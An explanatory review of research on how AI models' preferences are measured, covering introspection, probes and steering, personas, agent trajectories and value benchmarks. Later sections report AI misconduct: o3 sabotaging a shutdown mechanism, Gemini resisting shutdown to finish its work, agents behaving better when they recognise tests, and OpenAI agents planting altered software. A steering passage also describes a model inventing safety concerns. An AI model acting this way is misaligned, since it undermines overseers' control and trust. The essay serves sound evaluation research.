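*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) looks for signs of introspection in open models, where the network can be inspected. It calls a report faithful if it matches the model's choices, and grounded if it arises from the process that produces them. A model could learn to make choices and, separately, to describe them accurately. Its reports would then be faithful but not grounded.

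This experiment used the same kind of characters and compared copies of Qwen3 32B saved during training. In an early copy, choices correlated with the installed weights at 0.82, but reports correlated with choices at only 0.25. In a later copy, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well but never learned to report. A model's failure to describe a preference is therefore poor evidence that it lacks one.

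The researchers removed parts of the adapter layer by layer and found that the later copy held its preferences five or six layers earlier in the network than the first copy. They suspect that the parts of a network that put things into words can use a preference only if it arrives early enough. To test this, they trained Qwen3 14B, which otherwise couldn't report its preferences, changing only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, and its reports became much more accurate. This is better evidence than the comparison of copies because the researchers controlled where the model could store the preference.

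They then trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on one new character. Only one adapter in each pair gave faithful reports. They estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. Similarity averaged 0.34 for the faithful adapters and 0.08 for the others, where 1 would mean identical patterns. The parts that mattered most for one task also did more to reproduce the other task in the faithful adapters than in the unfaithful ones.

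The scores overlap too much to show whether an individual model is faithful. All the faithful adapters were also applied to the later copy of Qwen3 32B, and all the unfaithful ones to the early copy, so longer training could explain some of the difference. Still, a test like this could eventually help where nobody can check a report against behaviour, such as a model's statement about how it would like to be retired.

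### Preferences that nobody installed

A model that can describe preferences installed by fine-tuning may still be unable to describe those it acquired in ordinary training. Fine-tuning on a few thousand similar choices makes a recent, concentrated change to the network, which a single steering vector can sometimes reproduce. A dislike of dull lists that emerged from months of training on varied text may not have such a simple form.

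There is some evidence that models know things about themselves that others can't easily learn. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data, and they adjusted their predictions when their behaviour changed. But Plunkett and colleagues point out that a model can make these predictions by working out its answer and then describing it, without knowing why it gives that answer.

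Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested behaviour they had not installed. They asked nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was only 0.04 when the models saw a description of the situation, and rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions.

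The models did just as well, at 0.28, when asked about "capable AI agents in general". Other models' answers about themselves predicted a given model's behaviour at 0.35. Most of these self-reports' limited accuracy could therefore come from general knowledge of how assistants behave. Models also gave estimates of harmful behaviour that were 15 percentage points lower when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general.

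In this test, models had to predict rates of behaviour, which may be harder than predicting the weight of an attribute in a simple purchase. Some models also predicted a rate of 0% across an entire evaluation, which Blandfort and Pawar scored as no correlation. But Plunkett and colleagues' results for the new characters would also need Blandfort and Pawar's control. If GPT-4o mini could predict GPT-4o's choices of cereal as well as GPT-4o could, accurate reports wouldn't show that either model knows itself.

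Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned models on records of their own behaviour. This improved some predictions but changed the behaviour too, so a model partly described how it had behaved before the training.

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model harmful more generally. It lies somewhere between installed and ordinary tendencies. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that such models described themselves as more harmful, and as less harmful after further training corrected them. The effect was clearer in models trained on trivia than in those trained on code. But *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that self-reports can differ from behaviour, depending on the subject of the fine-tuning.

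Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue for a stricter standard in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, where a report counts as introspection only if it depends on internal states that nobody could infer from the input and the model represents those states as its own instead of merely using them. They applied this standard to experiments in which researchers add a steering vector for a concept to a model's activations and ask whether it notices an injected "thought". Claude models had sometimes noticed. Singh and colleagues added trials that left the activations unchanged but used the prompt to tell the model it was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too, so they may have been detecting only that something was unusual.

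Self-reports about preferences can be useful without meeting this whole standard. Someone who asks a model how heavily it weighs price against quality needs an accurate answer that will change if the weighting changes. Whether the model also represents the weighting as one of its own states matters more for claims about its self-awareness.

### Reading and moving a preference

Researchers can also look for a preference without asking the model to describe it. A **linear probe** is a formula that turns activations into a score. If x is the list of activations at some point in the network, the probe computes

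score = w·x + b,

which means multiplying each activation by a weight, adding up the results and adding a constant. A program finds the weights that best predict something the researchers already know, and they test the formula on new cases.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose which of two tasks to complete, and fitted utilities to the choices. They trained a probe to predict a task's utility from the activations at the end of the prompt. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87 on topics left out of the training.

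A probe could predict a model's utilities by picking up what a task is about, since models tend to like some topics more than others. Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on a separate program that only encodes the content of a text, and it predicted the utilities less well than the original probe. They also kept the tasks the same and changed the model's preferences with prompts such as "You adore cheese". The original probe's scores for tasks about cheese then moved closely in line with the model's choices (r ≈ 0.95).

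A probe can predict a model's choices without measuring anything the model uses to make them. Suppose a model avoids long tasks, and most of the long tasks in the training set are about mathematics. A probe could predict the model's choices well by detecting mathematics, even though the subject doesn't affect them.

Researchers can test for this by using the probe's weights as a steering vector. Adding c times w to the activations always raises the probe's own score, because

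w·(x + cw) + b = (w·x + b) + c(w·w),

so the informative result is whether the model's choices move as well. In Gemma, they did. Gilg and colleagues added the vector to the words of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. As they went from the strongest push against a task to the strongest push towards it, the chance that Gemma chose it rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

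Steering only one of two harmless tasks downward made Gemma avoid it, but steering it upward made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose it. Gemma may already have rated most harmless tasks about as highly as it could.

The vector affected more than the choice between tasks. When Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma in the vector's positive direction across the whole text, its compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 65%. Steering in the negative direction made it refuse harmless requests and invent safety concerns. The vector might therefore represent a general attitude for or against whatever the text describes, with preferences between tasks as one result. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out every alternative explanation, such as steering making a task stand out more.

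The same kind of steering produced no comparable change in Qwen, even though Qwen's probe predicted choices better than Gemma's did. The Qwen probe may have found something that correlates with the model's choices but doesn't influence them, or the method may not suit Qwen's architecture, which uses only some of its parts for each word.

Steering shows that the vector can change Gemma's choices, but not that Gemma normally chooses by it. The probe predicted best at layer 32, while steering worked best at layer 23, and Gilg and colleagues found several independent directions that also tracked preferences. They therefore claim to have found a preference vector, but not the only one. A probe also inherits any faults in the choices used to train it, so if a model picks tasks by guessing what the researcher wants, the probe will learn to predict those guesses.

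### The model's preference or the persona's

Gilg and colleagues trained their main probe on the Assistant, the character a model adopts when nobody asks for another. They then told Gemma to play other characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil man who enjoys suffering. The probe scored harmless replies 4.52 points above harmful ones for the Assistant, but 1.15 points below them for the evil man. The probe that used only the text's content still scored the harmless replies higher. In Qwen, the gap shrank but did not reverse.

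The evil persona's ranking of tasks correlated with the Assistant's at −0.15. A probe that could only predict what the Assistant likes should have done about as badly on the evil persona's choices, but its predictions correlated with them at 0.24. This correlation is weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation, but its positive sign suggests that the probe picked up something about the evil persona's own preferences. Steering had a much larger effect: across six personas, the same vector moved the chance of choosing a task from about 5% to 95% on average, and it could make the evil persona choose a helpful task.

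One reading is that the researchers measured the personas' preferences. A paragraph of instructions was enough to change what Gemma ranked highly, so the network has no single ranking apart from the character it plays. If one agent with its own tastes were behind all the personas, probes trained on different personas might lean towards the same ranking. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of this, and the probes leaned mainly towards the persona they were trained on. The researchers suggest that personas are better candidates than models for having welfare, because welfare seems to require broadly consistent preferences.

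On the other reading, the preference belongs to the model. Steering with one vector, found using the Assistant alone, influenced the choices of every persona tested. The same network computes the scores for each persona, although the persona affects which tasks score high. The Assistant also differs from the other personas because it is the one most users meet. It is reasonable to call its preferences the model's own as long as the model stays in that character.

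The evidence from Gemma fits the idea that the ranking belongs to the persona, while some of the machinery that turns it into choices belongs to the model. But this may not hold for every model or every way of creating a persona. When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist instead of prompting it, the Assistant's probe correlated with the sadist's preferences at −0.10, and the sadist's probe correlated with the Assistant's preferences at 0.05. In the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, a probe carried over to fine-tuned characters better than the similarity of their preferences would predict. The models differed in size and architecture, and the characters differed in how they were trained, so we can't tell which difference caused the different results.

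The same question arises for preferences trained in on purpose. GPT-4o held preference weights for 100 characters at once, and its report that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings describes how it chooses for Macbeth. The models that learned to take risks answered questions about themselves, but even those answers came from whichever persona was active.

A probe's score can mean the opposite when a model adopts a different persona. When the model is acting as the Assistant, a high score suggests a task that a helpful character would favour, but under the evil persona the same score may mark a request for a threatening letter. A developer who monitors an agent with a probe tested only on the Assistant could therefore misread its scores if the agent drifts into another role.

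## Records of agents at work

Probes, choices and interviews all start from a question that a researcher sets. A **trajectory** is the full record of an agent's messages, tool calls and results during a task. Because it shows how the agent system behaved while working, it is closer to an enacted preference than an answer is. But collecting and reading thousands of trajectories takes much more work than giving a model a questionnaire. If a model's answers predicted how agents built on it behave, researchers could mostly do without trajectories.

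### Whether answers carry over to agents

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that we have no good reason to expect this. They criticise any test in which a model reads a brief description of a situation and says what it would do, and the answer is taken as a measure of something as broad as safety. Examples include Chiu and colleagues' dilemmas and Mazeika and colleagues' choices between outcomes. Such a test needs **construct validity**, meaning that it measures what its makers say it measures. This requires two assumptions to hold. **Scaffold-generalisation** is the assumption that a model's answers carry over to its behaviour once a scaffold gives it tools, memory and a task. **Situation-generalisation** is the assumption that its behaviour in some real situations carries over to the others that matter.

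Two versions of one situation show how a questionnaire differs from a test of an agent at work. In the questionnaire version, a model reads that it works at an AI company, that an email says its weights will be retired tomorrow, and that it could secretly copy itself. It is then asked whether it would. In the agent version, the news is in a cheerful email about a software update, among a fire safety policy, a list of files and chat messages about lunch. Nobody mentions copying or asks a question. To copy itself, the agent would have to do several things the questionnaire doesn't require: notice the email, work out that it was the model being replaced, think of making a copy and find the right commands.

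The agent version of a task differs from the yes-or-no version in its inputs and in the outputs it allows, since the agent builds its actions out of small tool calls. The agent also interacts with its environment over many steps, so an early mistake or discovery changes what it faces later. The scaffold changes how the model processes the task, by prompting it to plan and by storing notes it can look up.

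Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite evidence that each of these differences affects how models behave. Small changes in wording alter models' answers, and models make more mistakes when their earlier replies contain errors. Access to tools raised one model's accuracy on questions about time from 3.9% to 27.3%, and a simple scaffold raised success at an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%.

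Much of this evidence concerns what a model can do, and a model could get better at puzzles without any change in what it tends to choose. Two other findings are more directly about what models tend to do. Models that usually refuse harmful requests in a chat often carry them out when acting as agents, even without a jailbreak. And when researchers gave a misaligned model standard safety training, it behaved well in chats but not in agentic tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary and the question open.

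They also consider two ways a model's answers about a described situation could still match what it would do in the real one. The model might react to the description as it would to the real situation, but the cheerful email makes that hard to believe. Or it might predict its own behaviour correctly, but Blandfort and Pawar found that models that saw only a description of a situation predicted their behaviour hardly better than chance.

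Results from tests of agents may also fail to generalise to other situations. We can judge a car from a few test drives because it behaves much the same on most roads, but we can't assume an agent will be as consistent across situations. Even a few bad exceptions can make it unsafe.

### When an agent recognises a test

An agent may behave differently in a test if it can tell the test from real work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite the developers' reports on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from the second half of 2025, as evidence that models increasingly recognise evaluations.

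Recognition distorts a result only if behaviour changes with it. If an agent recognises a share a of its tests, and shows some behaviour at rate q₁ in those tests and q₂ in the rest, then

measured rate = a·q₁ + (1 − a)·q₂.

Suppose an agent recognises 80% of its tests, and takes a forbidden shortcut in 2% of the tests it recognises and 20% of the tests it doesn't. Researchers will measure a shortcut rate of 5.6%. If the agent never mistakes real work for a test, its users will see 20%. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 5.6% estimate more precise but no closer to 20%.

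An agent may state that it is being tested without acting differently, so counting such statements can't show how much awareness of testing distorts behaviour. To measure that, researchers need to compare the agent's behaviour on the same task with and without clues that it is a test, such as an implausibly tidy inbox. They can also compare behaviour in tests with records of real use.

### Habits on everyday tasks

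Agents can do the same job well in different ways. When a parent asks how to limit a child's tablet use, for example, Claude asks which device it is, while GPT gives instructions for several. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured such differences.

To decide which habits to measure, three researchers and three language models each read 408 trajectories, in which eight models had done the same tasks. They proposed 716 differences and merged them into 23 behavioural axes. One axis records whether an agent asks the user questions before its first answer, after it, both or never. Others cover how it handles missing information, when it searches the web and whether it suggests next steps.

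Eighteen models then did 86 new tasks three times each, producing 4,644 trajectories. The models could search the web, run code and question a user played by GPT-5.6 Sol. Another model labelled each trajectory on every axis without knowing which model had produced it. In a check on 17 trajectories, its labels matched the human majority 83.5% of the time.

Most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions when information was missing. When a user's requirements conflicted, they usually explained the conflict and offered an alternative. Models from Qwen and Google more often filled gaps or changed requirements without saying so. For example, a user who doesn't drive could book a hotel based on a travel plan before discovering that the plan assumes a car.

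To test whether these habits depended on the tasks, Song and colleagues built a profile of one model from some of the tasks and looked for the most similar profile among those of all 18 models, built from the remaining tasks. When the first profile used only 10% of the tasks, the closest match was the same model 80.2% of the time and a model of the same family 98.9% of the time. Picking at random would find the same model 5.6% of the time.

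The similarity score is 1 minus the average difference between two models' labels. If one agent asks questions first in 60% of tasks and another does so in 30%, they differ by 0.3 on that axis. Pairs of GPT-5.6 models had an average similarity of 0.93. Pairs of Claude models averaged 0.77, below the average of 0.80 for all pairs, so a model's family isn't always a good guide to its habits.

These results show that habits persist across tasks of this kind when the user is simulated. Three people rated the simulated user's messages 4.55 out of 5 for naturalness, but a model may notice clues that people miss. An agent that always recognised the simulation could have an equally stable profile and still behave differently with real customers.

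Song and colleagues also asked 14 of the models about the same 23 habits. One question was "How does the assistant respond when the requested constraints cannot all be satisfied?" Each model answered every question ten times, with the options shuffled. On average, a model's most frequent answer matched its most common behaviour for 50.9% of the habits, compared with 33.3% for random answers. GPT-5.6 Terra did best, with 16 of 23 right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst, with 8.

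Random guessing on 23 questions has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so the five models that scored below 44% may have known nothing about their habits. Scoring better than random guessing doesn't establish self-knowledge either, because a model could get many axes right by describing what assistants usually do. The scoring is also harsh, because an agent that searches first in 45% of tasks and doesn't search at all in 40% gets no credit for answering "never".

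### Habits that instructions change

In the same study, researchers tested how easily habits change by telling two sizes of Gemma 4 to adopt the behaviour they showed least often on each axis. The table shows how often the requested behaviour occurred, in per cent, without and with the instruction.

| Axis | 31B, without | 31B, with | 12B, without | 12B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decorative symbols | 16.5 | 98.4 | 3.2 | 96.5 |
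| Guidance on next steps | 0.3 | 45.0 | 0.5 | 22.9 |
| Timing of web searches | 4.3 | 37.2 | 4.7 | 28.3 |
| Handling of missing information | 1.6 | 11.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Visible sources | 4.1 | 6.6 | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| Narration of the process | 0.6 | 2.7 | 7.6 | 17.4 |
| Average of all 23 axes | 3.6 | 23.0 | 3.3 | 21.5 |

Prompting changed the use of decorative symbols almost completely but barely affected whether the models cited sources throughout an answer. The changes in the two models were closely correlated (r = 0.91), so some habits seem harder to change than others, at least within this model family.

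A model's behaviour may change little after an instruction for reasons other than habit. Citing sources throughout requires finding them and keeping track of which source supports which claim, and a small model may not be able to do that. Some behaviours may also have been rare because the tasks gave little occasion for them, and an instruction can't change the tasks.

Fine-tuning had even less effect. Song and colleagues trained Gemma 4 12B on trajectories from Claude Opus 5, the model whose profile was furthest from Gemma's. Gemma's similarity to Opus was 0.604 before training and 0.601 or 0.607 afterwards, depending on the method. They tested only one small model, so training on another model's work may still pass on that model's habits in other cases.

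### Traits from public test runs

For *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 345,667 trajectories that other researchers had published for 21 benchmarks, covering work such as programming, web browsing and customer service. After removing unsuitable ones and taking at most 30 from each combination of model, task and harness, they analysed 27,803 trajectories from 80 models and 50 harnesses.

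Each trajectory was measured on 318 features. Of these, 211 came from a language model's labels for the actions in every step, such as planning or retrieving information. One example is how often a step with planning follows a step with reflection. The other 107 came from a program that counts kinds of words.

A model might seem to plan a lot only because its harness demands a plan. To allow for this, the researchers fitted a mixed-effects model to each feature:

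y = μ + α(task) + β(harness) + γ(model) + e.

Here y is the feature's value in one trajectory, μ is a baseline, α, β and γ are the effects of the task, harness and model, and e is the remainder. The adjustment subtracts the task and harness effects, then adds back their average to keep the original scale. If planning makes up 34% of an agent's actions, its task and harness account for 16 points, and these effects average 8 points across all trajectories, the adjusted value is 34 − 16 + 8 = 26%. Without γ, a model's habits would be attributed to a harness used mostly with that model.

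A feature then had to pass three filters:

- **Stability.** The researchers split each model's trajectories on a task into two random halves and correlated the halves' averages. They corrected the correlation r for the smaller samples with 2r/(1 + r), and required at least 0.7.
- **Consistency across tasks.** Models that score high on one task should tend to score high on others. The average correlation between tasks had to be at least 0.3.
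- **Differences between models.** The model had to account for at least 10% of the variation between trajectories.

The stability filter left 179 features, the consistency filter left 118, and the last filter left 79. The last threshold is low, since a feature can pass even if 90% of its variation is between trajectories of the same model. Such a feature may describe a model's average well but be a poor guide to its next job.

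Zhao and colleagues then used factor analysis, a method for identifying a few underlying dimensions that explain why features rise and fall together, and found six such dimensions.

| Factor | What a high scorer does | High | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States its next move at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o4-mini |
| Deliberate | Analyses each result before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Nano |
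| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-5 Codex, GPT-5.1 Codex |
| Responsible | Writes "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Qwen 3.6 27B, Qwen 3.7 Plus |
| Energetic | Narrates its checks in a cheerful first person | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, MiniMax M2.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 |
| Absolutist | Uses words such as "not", "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.6 Sol, MiniMax M2.1 |

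The features' names overstate what they measure. An agent that writes "please" and then deletes the wrong file would score as responsible. "Planful" measures only plans that appear in the record, so a model whose developer hides its reasoning could plan carefully and still score low. The labels behind the first two factors are also unreliable. When a person labelled 56 of the same steps, agreement with the language model was only 0.30, and 0.22 for planning, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A labeller that makes the same mistakes every time would still produce stable features, but they wouldn't measure what their names suggest.

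All 21 sources of trajectories are benchmarks, although the paper describes its data as coming from the wild. Its filters therefore can't detect evaluation awareness, because a habit that appears only in tests would look consistent across all the tasks.

### The comparison with personality questionnaires

Zhao and colleagues compared the six factors with models' answers about the Big Five personality traits. The average size of the correlations was 0.11, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Planfulness correlated with self-reported conscientiousness at 0.12, and the energetic factor with extraversion at 0.07. The correlation between the responsible factor and agreeableness was 0.20 in size, but in the wrong direction. The researchers put the typical correlation between people's self-reported traits and matching behaviour at about 0.30.

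The reported p-values imply that the comparison covered about 65 models. With that many, correlations between unrelated sets of scores would average about 0.10 in absolute value, so 0.11 is what we'd expect if the answers carried no information about the factors. But a sample of 65 is too small to show that models do worse than people on a particular trait. For planfulness and conscientiousness, the 95% interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.35, which includes the human figure.

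Personality questions may also be the wrong ones to ask. The talkative factor mostly measures how often someone uses articles and pronouns, which no Big Five item covers. The direct questions in AgentHabit did better than chance, perhaps because they named the behaviour being measured. Even so, about half the answers to them were wrong, and we can't say how much better specific questions work because the two studies score agreement differently.

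### Values in agent runs

In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what an agent gives priority to, rather than working habits such as planning. They built 4,335 tasks in simulated workplaces and services, each with a conflict between two values, such as loyalty and fairness. The task description doesn't mention the conflict, so it appears only in what the agent does. For each task, they wrote two example trajectories, one favouring each value, and a list of actions that distinguish them. A language model scored 14 models' trajectories against these lists, and the researchers used a Bradley-Terry model to turn the results into rankings.

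The researchers also gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions, and the models' value profiles differed markedly between the two formats. The paper includes a theorem too, but it establishes little more than that the profiles agree whenever both formats lead to the same distribution of behaviour. The comparison is better evidence against scaffold-generalisation than the theorem is.

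All 14 models ranked privacy last or second to last on a list of 14 everyday values, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had ranked it first in Chiu and colleagues' dilemmas. The two tests used different models, and "privacy" may also have meant something different in each, since the everyday list comes from a questionnaire written for people. Whether the evidence supports a claim that models care about privacy depends on the test.

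Dong and colleagues then ran three models in four harnesses: a plain loop of reasoning and acting, Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw. In 74% of cases, a model's score for a value differed by more than one point between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring harnesses. The researchers call these changes comparable to the differences between model families, which ranged from 0.33 to 1.25 points, but those are differences between averages over many values. The models differed much more on single values, with scores for scientific understanding, for example, ranging from 3.7 to 8.2.

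Some of the variation between harnesses may also be noise. The benchmark has an average of about 26 tasks per value. If a task's score varied across repeated runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the average scores of four identical harnesses on a value would still differ by about 1.2 points from highest to lowest. But noise is unlikely to explain the largest changes, such as GPT-5.4's rise from 4.08 to 8.48 in discomfort with ambiguity when it moved to Codex.

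The same harness can also move two models in opposite directions. Switching from the plain loop to Codex lowered GPT-5.4's closed-mindedness from 5.96 to 3.29 but raised Kimi K2.5's from 4.18 to 7.67. The correction that Zhao and colleagues used can't account for this because it assumes that a harness has the same effect on every model. With only these two models, it would estimate that Codex adds 0.41 points and subtract that from both scores. Kimi would still score 4.4 points higher than GPT-5.4 in Codex, although it scored 1.8 points lower in the plain loop.

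If a model mostly runs in one harness, its apparent traits may come from the combination of model and harness. Zhao and colleagues repeated their analysis leaving out one task at a time and found mostly the same factors. Leaving out one harness at a time would test more directly whether the traits depend on the harness.

Scoring values is also harder than scoring habits. When Song and colleagues had several judge models rate 408 trajectories on ten basic human values, the judges' agreement was 0.38, compared with 0.72 for the 23 habits. Dong and colleagues wrote separate criteria for each task and had psychologists review them, which should make values easier to score.

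The value rankings weren't hard to change. Dong and colleagues gave each agent a new order of five values, either in a prompt or as a skill, a packaged set of instructions that a harness loads. On average, prompts put 1.3 values in the exact position requested and skills put 3.7, compared with one for a random order. The comparison favors skills, because the researchers used the best of three harnesses for each agent but tried prompts only in the plain loop. Still, GPT-5.4 followed the requested order completely in Codex, so a company that installs a skill may alter an agent's priorities without changing the model.

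### Values in real conversations

Records of ordinary use largely avoid the problem of evaluation awareness, because the users are real. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study, started with 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude in one week of February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answers depended more on judgement than on fact. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then identified the values expressed in Claude's replies, so that no human had to read private conversations.

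The study found 3,307 values. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Many others depended on the subject. Claude tended to express healthy boundaries when giving relationship advice, historical accuracy when discussing controversial events, and human agency in discussions of the ethics of technology.

These values don't yet amount to a revealed preference. Claude gives up nothing by being professional in a cover letter, and professionalism is mostly what the user asked for. Claude also often repeated the user's own values, expressing the same value as the user in 20.1% of the cases where it supported what the user valued.

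The conversations in which Claude strongly resisted the user's values are more informative, because in them it gave up some helpfulness for something else. They made up 3.0% of the total and mostly involved requests for harmful or unethical content. Claude repeated the user's values in only 1.2% of them and stated its own more openly than usual. But they show a trade-off only in a narrow set of cases, where Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse.

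Huang and colleagues warn that a Claude model may be inclined to find helpfulness in another Claude model's replies. Human reviewers agreed with 98.8% of the values the model extracted, but agreeing that a label fits is easier than producing the same label independently. The study also used models that are now old and mostly chat conversations, so it can't show what Claude prioritizes when it has tools and a long task.

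### What a stable habit shows

Suppose the assistant that left out eleven names never counts its results before returning them, whether it is sorting lists, booking trips or drafting reports. That would be a stable habit, and a customer should know about it. The habit may have come from training that rewarded quick answers, but we can't use that to decide whether it is a preference, because a preference would have come from training too.

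The assistant may lack the skill to check its work. Planfulness, the factor most plausibly related to skill, was the only factor that rose with task success (r = 0.38), and it was also higher in newer models. If the assistant counts correctly on request, it has the skill, but the habit could still be a routine or a preference. Following the instruction doesn't rule out a preference, because assistants learn to put the user's wishes before their own.

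Or the habit may be a matter of style, like Gemma's decorative symbols, and affect how the work looks more than what the user gets. Counting names is clearly not a matter of style.

A preference should respond to what is at stake. Researchers could vary how many of its limited steps the assistant must use to check, and separately vary how much harm a missing name would do. If it checked more when mistakes did more harm, and less when checking took more steps, it would be weighing the harm against the steps. If it skipped the count whatever the stakes, a fixed routine would be the simpler explanation. Researchers would need to repeat this in several harnesses to find out whether the habit comes from the model or from the combination of model and harness.

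Researchers should then ask the assistant about that habit rather than about its conscientiousness. The question should name the task and the tools. Other models should also predict the assistant's behaviour, to control for general knowledge about assistants. A wrong answer wouldn't make the habit less real, since people also misjudge how often they check their work.

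## From what a system causes to what it prefers

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing sent so many requests to an internal server that it went down. Nothing suggests that any of them wanted the outage, which cut off a service they were using. A few days later, other agents put altered software where OpenAI's test system might have loaded it, but OpenAI found no evidence that the system ever did. A list of outcomes alone would include the apparently accidental outage but miss the deliberate attempt to get altered software loaded.

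An outcome is weaker evidence of a preference than a choice is, because more things contribute to it. In a choice experiment, the researcher knows which options the model had and which one it picked, although different mixtures of preference and belief can lead to the same pick. An outcome also depends on the agent's tools, permissions and instructions, on what other agents do, and on accidents. Leaving accidents aside,

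P(harm) = P(agent tries) × P(nothing stops it) × P(harm follows).

Suppose that in 40% of runs, one agent tries to delete files it should keep, but its permissions block nine in ten of those attempts. Another agent tries in 4% of runs, and nothing stops it. If nobody has a backup, both agents cause a loss in 4% of runs, even though the first tries ten times as often.

### Explaining an unwanted outcome

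Suppose a company asks an agent to remove duplicate records from its customer database, and the agent also deletes some records that aren't duplicates. Researchers can test rival explanations for the extra deletions by changing one element of the situation at a time.

| Explanation | What happened | What to change | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The agent favours a smaller database, whatever the company wants | Block the deletion tool | It looks for another way to remove customers |
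| Instruction followed literally | The company asked for no two records with the same name | Ask for one record per person | The deletions stop |
| Pressure from a scorer | An automatic check rewards fewer records | Make the check penalise lost customers | The deletions stop |
| Misunderstanding | The agent thinks two customers called Ana Silva are one person | Show it their dates of birth | The deletions stop |
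| Faulty set-up | The tool also deletes the next record in the list | Repair the tool | The deletions stop, though the agent gives the same commands |

An agent with a strong goal of having fewer records would keep deleting them under every change in the last four rows. An agent with a weaker goal might stop when clearly told to, so stopping doesn't rule out a mild preference for deleting. Causes can also combine. If the agent deletes customers only when it misreads the names *and* the check rewards fewer records, correcting either one will stop the deletions, and whichever is corrected first may look like the only cause.

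An agent's beliefs about its scorer can affect its behavior more than the scorer itself. If the agent expects a check that doesn't exist, removing the real one won't change what it does. Researchers therefore also need to vary what they tell the agent about how they will judge its work.

### Two models in two scaffolds

Researchers can separate a model's contribution from its scaffold's by running each of two models in the same two scaffolds. The figures here are invented and show the share of runs in which the company loses a customer record.

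| | Scaffold A | Scaffold B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 30% | 4% |
| Model 2 | 28% | 3% |

The scaffold explains nearly all of the difference in the rate. Moving from scaffold A to scaffold B lowers it by 26 points for one model and 25 for the other, while switching models changes it by only one or two points. With 200 runs of each combination, chance could produce even a gap of almost nine points between the two models in scaffold A, but not a drop of 25 points.

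If Model 1 lost records in 30% of runs in scaffold A and 28% in scaffold B, while Model 2 lost them in 4% and 3%, the difference would come from the model. If Model 1 lost records in 30% of runs in scaffold A and the other three combinations had rates near 4%, the cause would be the pairing of Model 1 with scaffold A.

A result like the one in the table compares the models only with each other, so it can't detect a tendency they share. Both might delete customer records whenever they can, and scaffold B might simply lack a deletion tool. Researchers should therefore count attempted deletions as well as lost records. If the models try to delete records just as often in scaffold B but its permissions stop them, their tendency hasn't changed. If they try less often because scaffold B's instructions require them to ask first, their tendency depends on what they infer the company wants.

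### Models that resisted shutdown

In 2025, researchers disagreed about behaviour that looked like a wish to survive. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even after being warned to comply. Other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, sabotaged it less often.

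Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested whether the instructions were to blame. The researchers ran 1,000 episodes of each version with Gemini.

| What Gemini faced | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| A shutdown notice before it had finished | 7% |
| The same, with an advance instruction to comply | 84% |
| The same, with shutdown explicitly taking priority over the task | 100% |
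| The same, with a warning that it would be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| A shutdown notice only after it had finished, with no instruction about priority | 100% |

The researchers counted it as a failure if Gemini did anything except immediately ask for the next problem, including trying to save its work or submit its answers early. The 7% figure therefore doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of episodes. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage.

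The version that gave shutdown priority also told Gemini to keep asking for problems. The researchers added this instruction because Gemini sometimes did nothing, treating inaction as the way to accept the shutdown. Some of the rise in compliance from 84% to 100% may therefore come from clarifying what Gemini had to do to comply. o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 episodes.

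Gemini's reasoning fits the explanation that it was trying to finish its work. Whenever it failed to comply after the advance instruction, it wrote that it needed to complete the task or avoid losing its progress. In 89% of these episodes, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge, compared with 33% of the episodes in which it failed to comply without the advance instruction. We'd need the same figures for episodes in which it complied to know whether this suspicion affected compliance.

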